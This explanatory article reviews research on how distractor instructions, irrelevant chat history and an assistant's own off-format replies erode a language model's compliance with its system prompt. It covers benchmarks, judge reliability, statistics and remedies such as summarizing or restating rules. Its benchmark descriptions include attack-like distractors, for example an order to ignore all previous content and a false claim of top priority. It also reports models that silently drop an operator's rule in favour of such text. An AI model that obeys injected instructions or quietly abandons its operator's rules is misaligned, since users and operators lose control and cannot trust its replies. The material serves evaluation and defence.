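Each test gives the model one real task, such as translating a text or extracting names and dates from it. The text is about 500 Chinese characters long, or the equivalent, and contains three distractors from a list of about 40. In one example, the user asks for the key entities in a report about a server failure. In the comments below the report, one colleague asks for lines of at most 15 characters, another reminds everyone to follow a style guide for Python code, and a manager wants the key points as a numbered list for a slide. The model should extract the entities and ignore all three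 requests.

GPT-4o judges each answer on five criteria: whether the model did the task, whether it ignored each of the three distractors, and whether the answer kept the right format and meaning. An answer passes only if it meets all five.

Su and colleagues placed the real instruction in three different positions. Scores for each position are available for one model, Qwen3-8B:

| Where the instruction stands | Where the text stands | Pass rate |
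|---|---|---|
| User message | The same message | 54.0% |
| User message | An earlier user message | 63.4% |
| System prompt | The user message | 60.0% |

Putting the instruction in the system prompt gave little protection. The model still failed two tests in five, and it did slightly better when the user gave the instruction after the text.

The benchmark is a close but imperfect measure of system-prompt compliance. Its system prompts set a single task rather than rules for every reply, as a help desk's system prompt does. The text also appears in a user's message, not in search results.

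Five of the 38 distractors in the paper's tables resemble attacks, such as an order to ignore all previous content or a false claim to have the highest priority. If the researchers drew three of the 38 at random for each text, about 35% of the texts contain at least one of these five.

A failure doesn't prove that the model followed a distractor, either. In the server example, the user didn't specify a format, and a chatbot might well present names and dates as a numbered list even without the manager's comment. The paper reports no scores for the same texts with the distractors removed, so some failures may only reflect how the models usually respond.

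### Model size and reasoning

The most surprising result is that, without reasoning, the smallest Qwen3 model passed more tests than the largest. The 0.6-billion-parameter model passed 65.97% on average across the three positions, compared with 37.6% for the 235-billion-parameter model.

Requiring all five criteria to be met makes this difference look larger than it would on any single criterion. If the criteria were equally difficult and independent, the smallest model would meet each one 92% of the time and the largest 82%. The largest model would still do clearly worse, although larger models score higher on most tests of ability.

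Su and colleagues attribute this to over-interpretation. A small model treats the whole text as material to process, while a larger one distinguishes the main document from commentary and then acts on the commentary as if it were addressed to the model.

To test this, they measured how surprising good and bad answers were to models of different sizes. The measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more probable. For an answer with $N$ tokens $x_1$ to $x_N$, it is

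$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before token $i$. The researchers divided the perplexity of answers that had failed badly by the perplexity of correct answers. A high ratio means that the model finds the bad answers much less natural. The ratio was 2.24 for the 0.6-billion model and 1.30 for the 32-billion one, although the 1.7-billion model had the highest ratio of all, at about 2.55.

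This fits the explanation, but the choice of answers may have produced some of the trend. All the bad answers came from the largest Qwen3 model, and the correct ones came from Gemini 3 Pro. Larger Qwen3 models probably write more like their largest relative, so they would assign its answers higher probability whether or not those answers followed a distractor. Even the 32-billion-parameter model assigned higher probability to the correct answers than to the bad ones on average.

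The trend also comes from a single model family, so it doesn't show that more capable models are generally worse at ignoring stray instructions. Models from other companies, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly scored higher than the Qwen3 models, though none resisted the distractors completely. Gemini 3 Pro's score warrants some caution because the model also wrote the tests and the model answers.

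Reasoning before answering lowered the scores of the Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters that use all their weights for every token, but raised the scores of the three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights at a time. Su and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when a model is large enough to filter out the noise, though they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of size from that of design. Size alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because one of the models that improved has only 30 billion parameters in total, slightly fewer than the largest model that got worse.

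When earlier replies were off-format, reasoning helped both of the models that Camassa and Shiller tested with and without it, probably because it gave them a chance to detect that those replies had broken an explicit rule. With a distractor, the model has to determine whom a sentence is addressed to, and more reasoning can lead it to act on a passing remark.

### Instructions inside realistic text

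DistractionIF always surrounds its distractors with realistic text, so it can't show what difference that text makes. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested the same conflicting instructions with and without realistic text around them, on 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI gpt-oss families.

One set of experiments puts up to five incompatible instructions into a single conversation. For example, the operator (the company running the system) may require one style of capitalization for the names in a file, while the user, a tool result and a saved note each require another. Software then checks which instruction the model followed. Most of the experiments use bare instructions of about one line.

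For 50 scenarios about calling tools or saving files, the researchers also wrote longer versions. The operator's instruction became one sentence in a prompt of about 200 words, and the competing instruction became one sentence in a user's request, a retrieved file or a page of notes. These are some of the results when the operator's instruction came first:

| Model | Operator's instruction followed, bare | In realistic text |
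|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.7% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, no reasoning | 47.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, reasoning | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 9.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 20.2% | 9.7% |

Realistic text made both gpt-oss models clearly less likely to follow the operator's instruction, which they had followed most reliably of all the models when it stood alone. Across both Qwen families, compliance fell significantly in six of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting and rose in eight.

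It is hard to attribute the decline on gpt-oss to the retrieved text in particular, because the operator's rule had also moved into the middle of a longer prompt, where it was easier to overlook, and only some of the competing instructions were in retrieved files. The percentages also leave out replies that followed none of the instructions. Such replies were common with gpt-oss because it often asked a question instead of acting.

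Even so, the bare version is probably less realistic, since few products have a one-line system prompt. A test that puts one short rule against one short contradiction may overestimate how reliably models follow the rule in real products.

In the larger experiment with bare instructions, some models rarely followed the operator's system prompt when a conflicting instruction came later in a user message, tool result or note. The Qwen 3 models followed the operator 6% to 17% of the time, the Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models 63% and 76%. Laddha and colleagues note that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an instruction hierarchy, although the families differ in other ways too.

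Models gave somewhat less weight to retrieved instructions than to users' instructions. When a user and a tool result disagreed, every model followed the user more often. Even without a conflict, most models were less likely to carry out an instruction from a tool than one from a user. At most 2.9% of the replies to a pair of conflicting instructions pointed out the conflict or hedged, so a user would seldom learn that the model had dropped a rule.

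These were all direct contradictions, such as two different names for the same file. An invitation to drop a party popper emoji conflicts much less with a rule against emoji, because it isn't addressed to the chatbot and doesn't describe how a reply should look. The figures for the operator's instruction are therefore probably worse than they would be for a system prompt that conflicts only with stray remarks.

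### Irrelevant chat history

A context can also contain old conversation unrelated to the current request. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) adds such material to 11 existing tests of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, compares each original test with versions that include an irrelevant document, an irrelevant chat or a misleading passage written to resemble the question. The chats came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

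All seven models did worse with an irrelevant chat in the context. The table gives the average over the 11 tests and the score on one of them, a simulation in which the model acts as a shop's customer-service agent and must follow the shop's written policy.

| Model | Average, clean | Average, irrelevant chat | Shop agent, clean | Shop agent, irrelevant chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 62.5 | 74.8 | 40.0 |
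| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 59.4 | 63.9 | 36.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 54.9 | 67.8 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 56.9 | 66.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 58.8 | 49.3 | 53.9 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 58.4 | 46.5 | 48.7 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 32.4 | 23.0 | 10.2 | 6.1 |

The averages fell by between 16.1% and 29.2%. They are harmonic means, so one very low score can reduce them a lot. With irrelevant documents, for example, the harmonic mean for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell by 64%, while the ordinary mean of the same 11 scores fell by about 25%.

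The shop simulation is the closest of these tests to a help desk, and the four strongest models lost 28 to 36 points on it. A model can fail the simulation by breaking the shop's policy, but also by misunderstanding the customer or calling the wrong tool. NoisyBench also doesn't test compliance with rules of tone or format, so its results show that an irrelevant chat makes models less reliable in general, but they don't measure how many system-prompt violations it causes.

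The noisy versions were longer than the clean ones, which could account for some of the loss. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in the shop simulation fell only about four points with an irrelevant document, compared with 35 with an irrelevant chat. Unless the chats were much longer than the documents, their content or form must have mattered. One possible reason, which Lee and colleagues did not test, is that an old chat contains requests and assistant replies, so it looks more like part of the current conversation than an encyclopedia passage does.

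They also argue that random text alone can undermine a model's alignment, citing Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on BBQ, a test of social bias. In their results table, however, 60.5 is the score with the passages written to resemble the question. An irrelevant chat lowered the score to 84.0 and an irrelevant document to 90.0.

Giving the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator raised their scores in clean contexts, but in noisy contexts they scored lower than they did without tools. The researchers suggest that models with tools rely too heavily on the tools' results and may search repeatedly on the basis of a misleading passage. When the context contained distractors, answers with longer reasoning were less accurate, though the hardest questions may simply have led to the longest reasoning.

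### Both routes at the help desk

If one of the emoji in the reply about the printer was a party popper, the model could have been accepting the student's invitation or copying the student's style. The invitation can't explain the rest of the reply, because the student didn't ask anyone to shout or write five lines. Most of what went wrong at turn 3 therefore seems to have come from copying the student's style, the influence that researchers have tested least.

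The library could check this with four versions of the post, all containing the same news about the printer. Suppose that it collected 100 replies to each version and counted those that broke a rule:

| Version of the post | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sober prose | 4 | 10 |
| The student's style | 24 | 31 |

With these invented numbers, the student's style adds about 20 violations and the invitation adds six or seven, so a filter that removed stray instructions from retrieved text would leave most of the added violations. It would prevent most of them if the numbers were reversed.

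Deleting everything that looks like an instruction would also remove useful information. A library page may tell visitors to insert their card before printing, and a visitor who asks how to print needs to know that. The chatbot has to pass the instruction on without treating it as addressed to itself. The party popper is a harder case because the student did invite readers to respond, and a model that treats the post as a message to itself may treat the emoji as a friendly answer.

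Unlike many system prompts, the library's contains only two rules, so neither can get lost in a long prompt. If the library later added 200 words about fines, events and room bookings, the rule against emoji would be part of a longer prompt, more like the operator's instruction in the realistic scenarios, and the chatbot might follow it less often.

The visitor's writing could cause the same trouble without retrieved text. If someone asks "omg is the printer back??" and adds a row of emoji, the model may answer in the same style. The results from Blevins and colleagues suggest that the visitor's style would have less influence than the assistant's own earlier replies, which by turn 4 include the excited one about the printer.

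## How robustness to contaminated context is measured

The library could measure how much a contaminated context reduces its chatbot's compliance with the system prompt by asking the same final question, such as how to book a study room, after three histories. The first is short and clean, and the second is contaminated. The third is a filler history, which adds enough neutral text to the clean history to match the length of the contaminated one.

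If $C$ is the share of final replies that comply, length costs $C_{\text{clean}} - C_{\text{filler}}$, and contextual interference is

$$I = C_{\text{filler}} - C_{\text{contaminated}}$$

Some experiments have no filler condition. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem either alone or after the assistant had already answered it wrongly. With mistakes in the context, even strong models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 38% worse in math and 40% worse in coding. In smaller models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Each repetition also made the conversation longer, so length could account for a little of this further drop. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a study of long chains of simple steps, notes that related work also doesn't compare the inserted text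 with an irrelevant block at least as long.

### Choosing the filler and the violations

When a rule covers every reply, neutral filler is hard to find because any assistant message either follows the rule or breaks it. Huang and colleagues used Wikipedia passages in place of replies, but such a passage would exceed the library's two-sentence limit. The library could instead put the filler in retrieved documents, such as plain parking notices.

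As in VerIFY, the compliant replies also serve as good examples, and the contaminated history replaces some of them with bad ones. The formula therefore measures the combined effect of adding bad examples and losing good ones, and can't separate the two. This is reasonable to measure, because when a real chatbot breaks a rule, its history also gains a bad example in place of a good one.

Measuring how the damage grows takes more than one contaminated version. The library could include ten-turn versions in which none, one, three or all of the earlier replies break the rule. It could also move a single violation from the start of the history to the end. Plotting compliance against the number of violations shows whether the first one causes most of the harm, which a summary such as N50 can't.

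### Two hundred conversations per condition

Suppose the library runs 200 conversations in each condition. The chatbot complies in 184 of them after the clean history (92%), 178 after the filler (89%) and 122 after the contaminated history (61%). Length then lowers compliance by 3 percentage points, and interference lowers it by a further 28.

Another 200 conversations would give slightly different figures. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for this uncertainty. If the samples are independent, the 95% margin on the interference is

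$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{200} + \frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{200}} \approx 0.08$$

or about 8 points, so the true value probably lies between 20 and 36. The margin on the effect of length is about 6 points, twice the measured effect, so the library couldn't tell whether length did anything at all. It would need about 730 conversations per condition just to bring that margin down to 3 points.

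This calculation assumes that each condition uses its own set of questions. It would be better to ask the same 200 questions after each of the three histories. Some questions invite a long answer whatever came before, and comparing each question with itself cancels out that variation. The margin then depends on how often the two replies to the same question differ in compliance. If 60 questions get a compliant reply only after the filler and 4 only after the contaminated history, interference is still 28 points, but the margin shrinks to about 7. With separate questions, the same precision would take about 280 conversations per condition.

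The margin can also be far too small. If the library wrote 20 questions and asked each in ten wordings, it would have 200 conversations but much less information than 200 different questions would give. On one reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that allowing for the overlap tripled the standard error, which would turn a margin of 8 points into 24. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole questions instead of individual wordings, and cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

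The same paper recommends a null test, which compares two samples that should not differ. The library could run the filler condition twice. If the two runs differed by ten points, something would be wrong with the test.

Making the model always choose its most likely next word would remove the randomness from its replies, but Miller advises against this. A chatbot that follows its system prompt in 60% of its replies to a question might then follow it every time, so the test would no longer measure the behavior visitors see. Collecting several replies to each question reduces the noise without changing the behavior.

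### Pre-written and self-generated histories

This design needs pre-written histories because the researcher has to control which replies break the rule in order to identify the cause. But the design doesn't measure how often the chatbot would produce such a history by itself. If only 5% of the library's conversations became contaminated, interference of 28 points would lower average compliance by 1.4 points.

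Self-generated histories show how often the problem arises and which kinds of violation a particular model tends to commit. Their drawback is that other factors vary along with the violations, so a conversation with many violations may also be longer or have a more excitable visitor.

A pre-written reply may not sound like the tested model's own writing, which could make it easier for the model to ignore. This may matter less than expected, because when Nam and colleagues inserted wrong answers at random in their multiple-choice tests, even errors that the models would have been unlikely to make lowered performance.

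Pre-written histories pose a different problem when the chatbot can act, for example by renewing a book, because the history may record a mistake that never happened in the library's database. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments on self-conditioning had no outside environment for an error to change, so they could not separate the effect of a recorded error from the effect of its consequences. Pre-written histories work well for testing tone and format, because errors in these change nothing outside the conversation.

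#### Why successive violations correlate

Because some conversations are harder than others, a log of self-generated ones can suggest a snowball effect where there is none. A short calculation gives the size of this false effect. If no reply influences any other, and the conversations' violation rates have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$P(\text{violation after violation}) = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

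$$P(\text{violation after compliance}) = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

and the gap between them is $\sigma^2/(\mu(1-\mu))$. For the earlier example, with violation rates of 1% and 21%, the mean is 0.11, the variance 0.01 and the gap 10 points. If there were also a real snowball effect, the raw gap would include both.

The library could avoid this by running the same scripted conversation many times and comparing only those runs with each other, much as Okamoto and colleagues' procurement test did. Even then, a reply that breaks the rule may differ in other ways, such as containing more facts, so editing the reply gives a cleaner comparison.

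### SysBench

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether models follow system prompts, using conversations that the models partly write themselves. It has 500 system prompts, most of them from user logs and chatbot developers, each with five scripted user messages. The prompts contain rules about actions, content, background, role, format and style. About a fifth of the user messages conflict with the system prompt. Annotators wrote a checklist of the rules that apply to each message, 2.4 on average, and GPT-4o judged each reply against its checklist.

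The benchmark reports three scores. The constraint score is the average share of applicable rules that a reply satisfies. The instruction score is the share of replies that satisfy all of them. The session score measures how far a conversation gets before its first failure. If $a_{ij}$ is 1 when reply $j$ in session $i$ satisfies every rule and 0 otherwise, then for $m$ sessions of $n$ turns

$$\text{session score} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{t} a_{ij}$$

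The product becomes 0 at the first failure and stays there. A session that first fails at turn 3 therefore scores 2 out of 5, even if the last two replies are perfect.

GPT-4o, which had the best session score of the 16 models, scored 87.1% on constraints, 76.4% on instructions and 54.4% on sessions. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current chatbots, but comparing the three measures is still useful. The session score is low mainly because each turn adds another chance to fail. Among sessions whose questions built on each other, GPT-4o's chance of a first failure was 15% at turn 1 and between 18% and 23% at each later turn, with no steady rise.

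GPT-4o got through all five turns without a failure in 31.6% of sessions. If replies had been independent, with the same average success rate, the figure would have been at most 26%, so failures were somewhat concentrated in particular sessions. This would happen if some system prompts were harder to follow than others, or if one failure made later ones more likely. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

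Qin and colleagues then replaced each model's earlier replies with correct ones written by annotators and measured the change in the instruction score. Scores mostly improved in conversations whose questions built on each other. When the questions were independent, the changes were no larger than those at turn 1, where there is no history to replace, so any change must be noise.

The independent questions resemble a help desk more closely, because in the other conversations a correct earlier reply also supplies information that the next answer needs. SysBench therefore provides little evidence of interference. It isn't strong evidence against it either, because the history contained at most four replies, and different rules could apply at different turns, so an earlier violation may have concerned a rule that the next question didn't involve.

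### Programs and model judges

A program can check many rules exactly, such as whether a reply contains emoji. It gives the same verdict every time, and nothing in the conversation can influence it. But it can still be wrong. For example, a simple sentence counter may find three sentences in "We open at 9 a.m. on Sundays. Closing time is 5." Such errors can distort a result as well as add noise. In *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a study of yes-or-no verdicts by language models, the first version of the program that read the verdicts recognized "no" more readily than "yes," which made the main effect look smaller.

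No simple program can decide whether a sentence is plain or a persona is convincing, so researchers usually have another language model judge compliance with such rules. In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how well these judges find violations. They simulated 318 customer-service conversations for airlines, health care and insurance. In each one, they secretly replaced some of the agent's guidelines with incompatible versions. An agent that followed the altered guidelines broke the original ones, so the researchers knew which turns contained violations. The conversations averaged 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

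The judge had to name the guideline that applied at each turn and decide whether the agent had broken it. These are the ranges across the three industries:

| Judge | Violations detected | Conversations judged entirely correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 11–18% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for this task | 87–89% | 39–51% |
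| Qwen3-8B | 26–32% | 1–2% |

The right-hand column makes the judges look less accurate than they are. A judge that had a 93% chance of being right on each turn, independent of the others, would get every turn right in only about 30% of such conversations. The violations were also unusually hard to spot, because the researchers kept only the altered guidelines that had fooled a judge during construction. The trained Qwen model's good result shows that a small judge can learn this task, though its training data came from the same process as the test data.

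Most of GPT-5's errors came from matching a turn to the wrong guideline. It also tended to be too strict with compliant turns and too lenient with violations. For example, it sometimes failed a turn for lacking exact wording that the guideline didn't require, but passed one in which the agent kept talking instead of transferring the customer to a human.

GPT-4o missed nearly half of these violations, yet it is the judge in both SysBench and DistractionIF. Qin and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts on 97.3% of 224 checklist items. Judging is much easier in SysBench because the checklist specifies which rules apply. But when most items are compliant, a judge can also miss many of the violations and still have high agreement. At the usual violation rate, about 29 of the 224 items would have been violations. If all six disagreements were violations that GPT-4o missed, it missed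 about a fifth of the violations.

A judge's errors shrink the measured interference. Suppose it wrongly flags a share $f$ of compliant replies and misses a share $m$ of violations. If these rates are the same after every history,

$$I_{\text{measured}} = (1 - f - m)\,I$$

With 5% false alarms and 20% missed violations, the library's 28-point difference would appear as 21 points. The library could correct for these errors by having people label a sample of replies to estimate both rates.

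Verdicts also depend on how many rules the judge is given at once. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judges 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification, either one at a time or all together. The verdicts differed significantly between the two methods for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and the judge was almost always more lenient when given the whole set. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given all the rules.

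Neither method is necessarily right, because one rule can legitimately change the meaning of another. But for a simple set of rules like the library's, separate verdicts on length and emoji are easier to check against a person's. All three conditions have to use the same method.

The judge should also be a different model from the one that wrote the test material. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked 21 judges by how well they found a single flaw in one of two conversations. GPT-5.5, which had generated and checked the conversations, came second. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third.

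### Judges that read the contaminated history

If three emoji-filled replies can make a chatbot more likely to use emoji, they might also make a judge that reads them more likely to accept emoji. The judge would then miss more violations after a contaminated history than after filler. In the library's example, suppose it misses 20% of violations after the filler but 35% after the contaminated history, with 5% false alarms in both. The measured interference would fall from 21 points to 15, and the test would understate interference most where it was worst.

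None of these studies directly tests system-prompt compliance in contaminated context. In the closest evidence, Temkit had 12 models judge code, online comments and meals, with each item shown either on its own or after a series of the model's earlier verdicts, most of which were the same. The earlier verdicts changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as large for items on which the model had been uncertain, and 5 earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50.

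Temkit describes this as a shift towards the earlier verdicts. However, the paper's formula gives such a shift a positive score, and the average score is negative, so the direction of the shift is less certain than its size. The judges were also reading their own earlier verdicts rather than off-format replies from someone else. Still, the result is a good reason to start a new conversation for every reply that a judge scores.

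A judge can check a rule like "at most two plain sentences" using only the system prompt, the last question and the reply. Other rules require the history, such as one that tells a chatbot to greet each visitor only once. For those rules, the library can test whether contamination influences the judge by attaching the same final reply to a clean history and a contaminated one. If the rule applies equally after both, the verdicts should match, and any difference comes from the judge.

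### Different scores, different winners

Once every reply has a verdict, the ranking of chatbots can still depend on how the verdicts are combined. Suppose that three chatbots each have 100 conversations of ten replies:

- Chatbot A keeps the rule throughout 60 conversations. In the other 40, it complies once and then never again.
- Chatbot B breaks the rule at turn 3 of every conversation and complies in all the other turns.
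- Chatbot C complies for seven turns in every conversation and then stops.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant replies | 64% | **90%** | 70% |
| Conversations with no violation | **60%** | 0% | 0% |
| Average number of replies before the first violation | 6.4 | 2 | **7** |

Each chatbot does best on one score. The average is adequate for the library, where one row of emoji does little harm. The second row matters more if another program has to read every reply in a conversation. Chatbot C looks best in the third row, although it never recovers from a violation and Chatbot B always does. To detect a snowball effect, researchers also need to report how often a chatbot complies after it has broken a rule.

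Compliance measures can rank the same models differently. In SysBench, Llama 3.1 70B satisfied slightly more constraints than DeepSeek-V2 (76.6% against 76.1%) and completed more sessions without any failure (16.0% against 11.8%), but DeepSeek-V2 had the higher session score (39.6% against 36.6%).

Scores based on the first failure also magnify small differences in reliability. Sinha and colleagues define a model's horizon as the number of steps at which its chance of a perfect record falls below a threshold, usually 50%. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the horizon is about $\ln 0.5 / \ln p$. A chatbot that complies 98% of the time has a horizon of 35 replies, and one that complies 99% of the time has a horizon of 69.

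All-or-nothing scores can also fall to zero and stay there. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. With 80 rules or more, practically no essay satisfied all of them. A model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would satisfy all 80 in fewer than 2% of essays, so a model can score zero while complying fairly well. A contaminated history cannot lower a score that is already zero, so the measured interference would be zero whatever the history contained.

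The effect is milder with few rules but still large. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots for behavior such as flattery and claims of human feelings. Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the individual checks but failed at least one check on 32.2% of the queries.

Plotting compliance turn by turn shows details that all these scores lose. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) scored research proposals after every turn, using a judge that saw the transcript only up to that point. When the user kept pressing for changes, the share of Gemini Flash-Lite's proposals that fell short of full adherence rose from 42.1% at turn 1 to 78.9% at turn 2, then only to 86.8% by turn 5. Most of the increase came from a single message, which a five-turn average would have hidden.

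## Cleaning the context and restating the rules

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change its context by removing or summarizing earlier replies, repeating the rules near the end of the conversation, or correcting a bad reply before storing it. Most tests of these methods didn't measure system-prompt compliance, so much of the evidence is indirect.

### Removing or summarizing earlier replies

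Huang and colleagues tested how much of the conversation history models need. They gave four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, different versions of the history from real conversations and had them answer each user message after the first. A GPT-5 judge then compared these answers with those written from the full history.

| What the model read besides the new message | Quality compared with the full history |
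|---|---|
| Every user message, with a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
| Only the previous user message and reply | Often about equal |
| Every user message, with a placeholder for each reply | Slightly worse |
| Nothing | Much worse |

The first two options used about an eighth of the context. Summaries also made the median answer about 25% shorter. Huang and colleagues explain this difference by noting that models with the full history tend to repeat their earlier answers. The models may also have imitated the summaries, which had replaced their own replies. If so, summaries would be good examples for a chatbot that should be brief but bad ones for a chatbot that should write long, structured answers.

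The researchers also trained a filter that decides before each answer whether to include the earlier replies. It estimates the probability $P$ that the judge would prefer an answer written with them, then subtracts a penalty for their length:

$$\text{score} = P - \lambda L$$

Here $L$ is the length of the earlier replies relative to the average, and $\lambda$ sets how much length counts. The software includes the replies if the score reaches a chosen threshold. With GPT-5.2, the filter kept over 99% of the performance of the full history while using 87% of the tokens. Summaries save many more tokens, partly because the filter keeps either all the replies or none.

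The judge rated answers for quality and relevance, not for whether they obeyed a system prompt. A filter trained on those ratings could keep a reply because it contains a useful fact, even if the reply is full of emojis that the system prompt forbids.

A summary removes some violations but preserves others. "The second-floor printer works and costs ten cents a page" leaves out the student's excitement, but if a sales chatbot has offered a forbidden discount, an accurate summary repeats the offer. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) found that summaries preserved errors in 107 database tasks that a simulated user explained a piece at a time. GPT-5.4-mini solved 56% of the tasks with the full history, 69% without its earlier replies, and between 48% and 53% with faithful summaries. None of the 340 summaries that the researchers checked pointed out an error,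 so the model's mistakes carried forward.

Omitting replies can also make a task impossible. In the same paper's simulation of telephone support, the results of diagnostic checks appeared only on the assistant's side of the conversation. Three models solved 68% to 79% of the cases with the full history. Without the assistant's replies, they solved none and repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps.

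### Context editing by model makers

Model makers' tools for cleaning the context mostly remove text other than the assistant's replies. Anthropic's *Context editing*, a developer guide that covers its 2026 models, describes how to clear old tool results and hidden reasoning while keeping the assistant's visible replies. By default, clearing tool results starts only when the input exceeds 100,000 tokens, and it keeps the three most recent tool uses. The library's six short turns would not reach that limit. The library could lower the limit to remove the forum post, but the chatbot's own excited replies would remain as examples for it to follow.

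Clearing text also costs money. Companies charge less for the unchanged beginning of a prompt because they can reuse earlier computation, but if something is removed from the middle, the model has to reprocess everything after it. Anthropic therefore advises developers to clear enough at once to make the reprocessing worthwhile.

Another option is compaction, which replaces a long history with a compressed version. Anthropic considers its summary-based version less suitable for tasks that need precise recall of early details. The version described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* returns encrypted data for the model to continue from, so developers can't check whether bad examples remain in it.

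Developers can also edit the assistant's replies, but with Anthropic's recent models, changing an earlier turn can invalidate the hidden reasoning in every later turn. For accounts created since August 31, 2026, the service rejects a request containing invalidated reasoning unless the developer agrees to drop it. Developers can avoid this by correcting a reply before the next turn.

### Editable transcripts

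*Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) describes a way for users to change the conversation history. If a user asked about Ireland's economy but meant Iceland's, they can say so in an "Edit History" mode. The model then rewrites the whole conversation as if they had asked about Iceland, instead of adding a correction below the mistake.

Seventeen people, mostly technology professionals, tried three tasks with both an ordinary chat and the editable one. They rated the editable version as cleaner, clearer and easier to use, and were less inclined to start over. In three example pairs, editing reduced the average transcript from 581 tokens to 238. Participants were also more confident that the chatbot would follow their updated constraints, but the study didn't test whether it did. Some complained that rewriting had removed useful information.

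A library visitor who can't see the system prompt wouldn't know to request an edit, but the software could request one by telling a model to rewrite every assistant message in two plain sentences. Barry and Hines's prompt for the rewriting model already allows for this kind of change, with the example of making both speakers sound like pirates.

The rewriting model would have to read the contaminated history, however, and might imitate it. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* found a similar problem in a model that only had to list what the user wanted. When it could also read the assistant's replies, the final accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on math and from 53% to 11% on code. These were single runs on small sets of problems, but the drops are large. It is probably safer to give the rewriting model one reply at a time, together with the rules.

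### Repeating the rules

Software can also add a reminder to the conversation instead of changing its history. Dongre and colleagues tried this in simulated customer-service conversations, where the tested model played the customer and was reminded of its goal at turns 4 and 7. Averaged over all turns, its divergence from GPT-4.1 fell by 6% to 12%, depending on the model. A judge's score for how well it kept to its goal and character rose by 16% to 27%, including from 2.7 to 3.4 out of 5 for Llama 3.1 70B. The paper also mentions larger reductions in divergence, but they come from a table with different baseline scores. The reminders helped the models pursue a goal, so these results are weaker evidence that reminders would help a model follow a rule about format.

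*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of reminder in a larger experiment. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Judges rated how strongly the symptoms showed on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6.

A two-sentence reminder to stay in character slowed the later decline by 22% to 27%, and repeating the whole persona slowed it by 35% to 38%. The most effective method, which slowed it by 87%, used a second model to identify what had changed and write a specific correction. The second model saw the judges' ratings for each symptom, so it could steer the student directly towards a better score. A chatbot with a persona that is harder to measure would probably benefit less. Waiting for signs of drift before giving a reminder worked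 no better overall than giving reminders on a fixed schedule.

None of the reminders stopped the decline. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, while the replies that had strayed from the persona remained.

The earlier odds example shows why this matters. The instruction starts with odds of 50 to 1 in its favor, and each contrary reply divides them by three. Suppose that a reminder multiplies the odds by 50:

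| Contrary replies | Compliance without help | With a reminder | With the contrary replies deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 91% | 98% |
| 10 | Under 1% | 4% | 98% |

A reminder may work better at first because it comes after the bad replies. In IHEval, models complied almost as well as usual when the user stated the rule after an off-format exchange. But the next violation will come after the reminder, and the older ones will remain in the context and reinforce it. This may be why compliance in SEQUOR recovered whenever the user gave a new rule, then fell faster than before.

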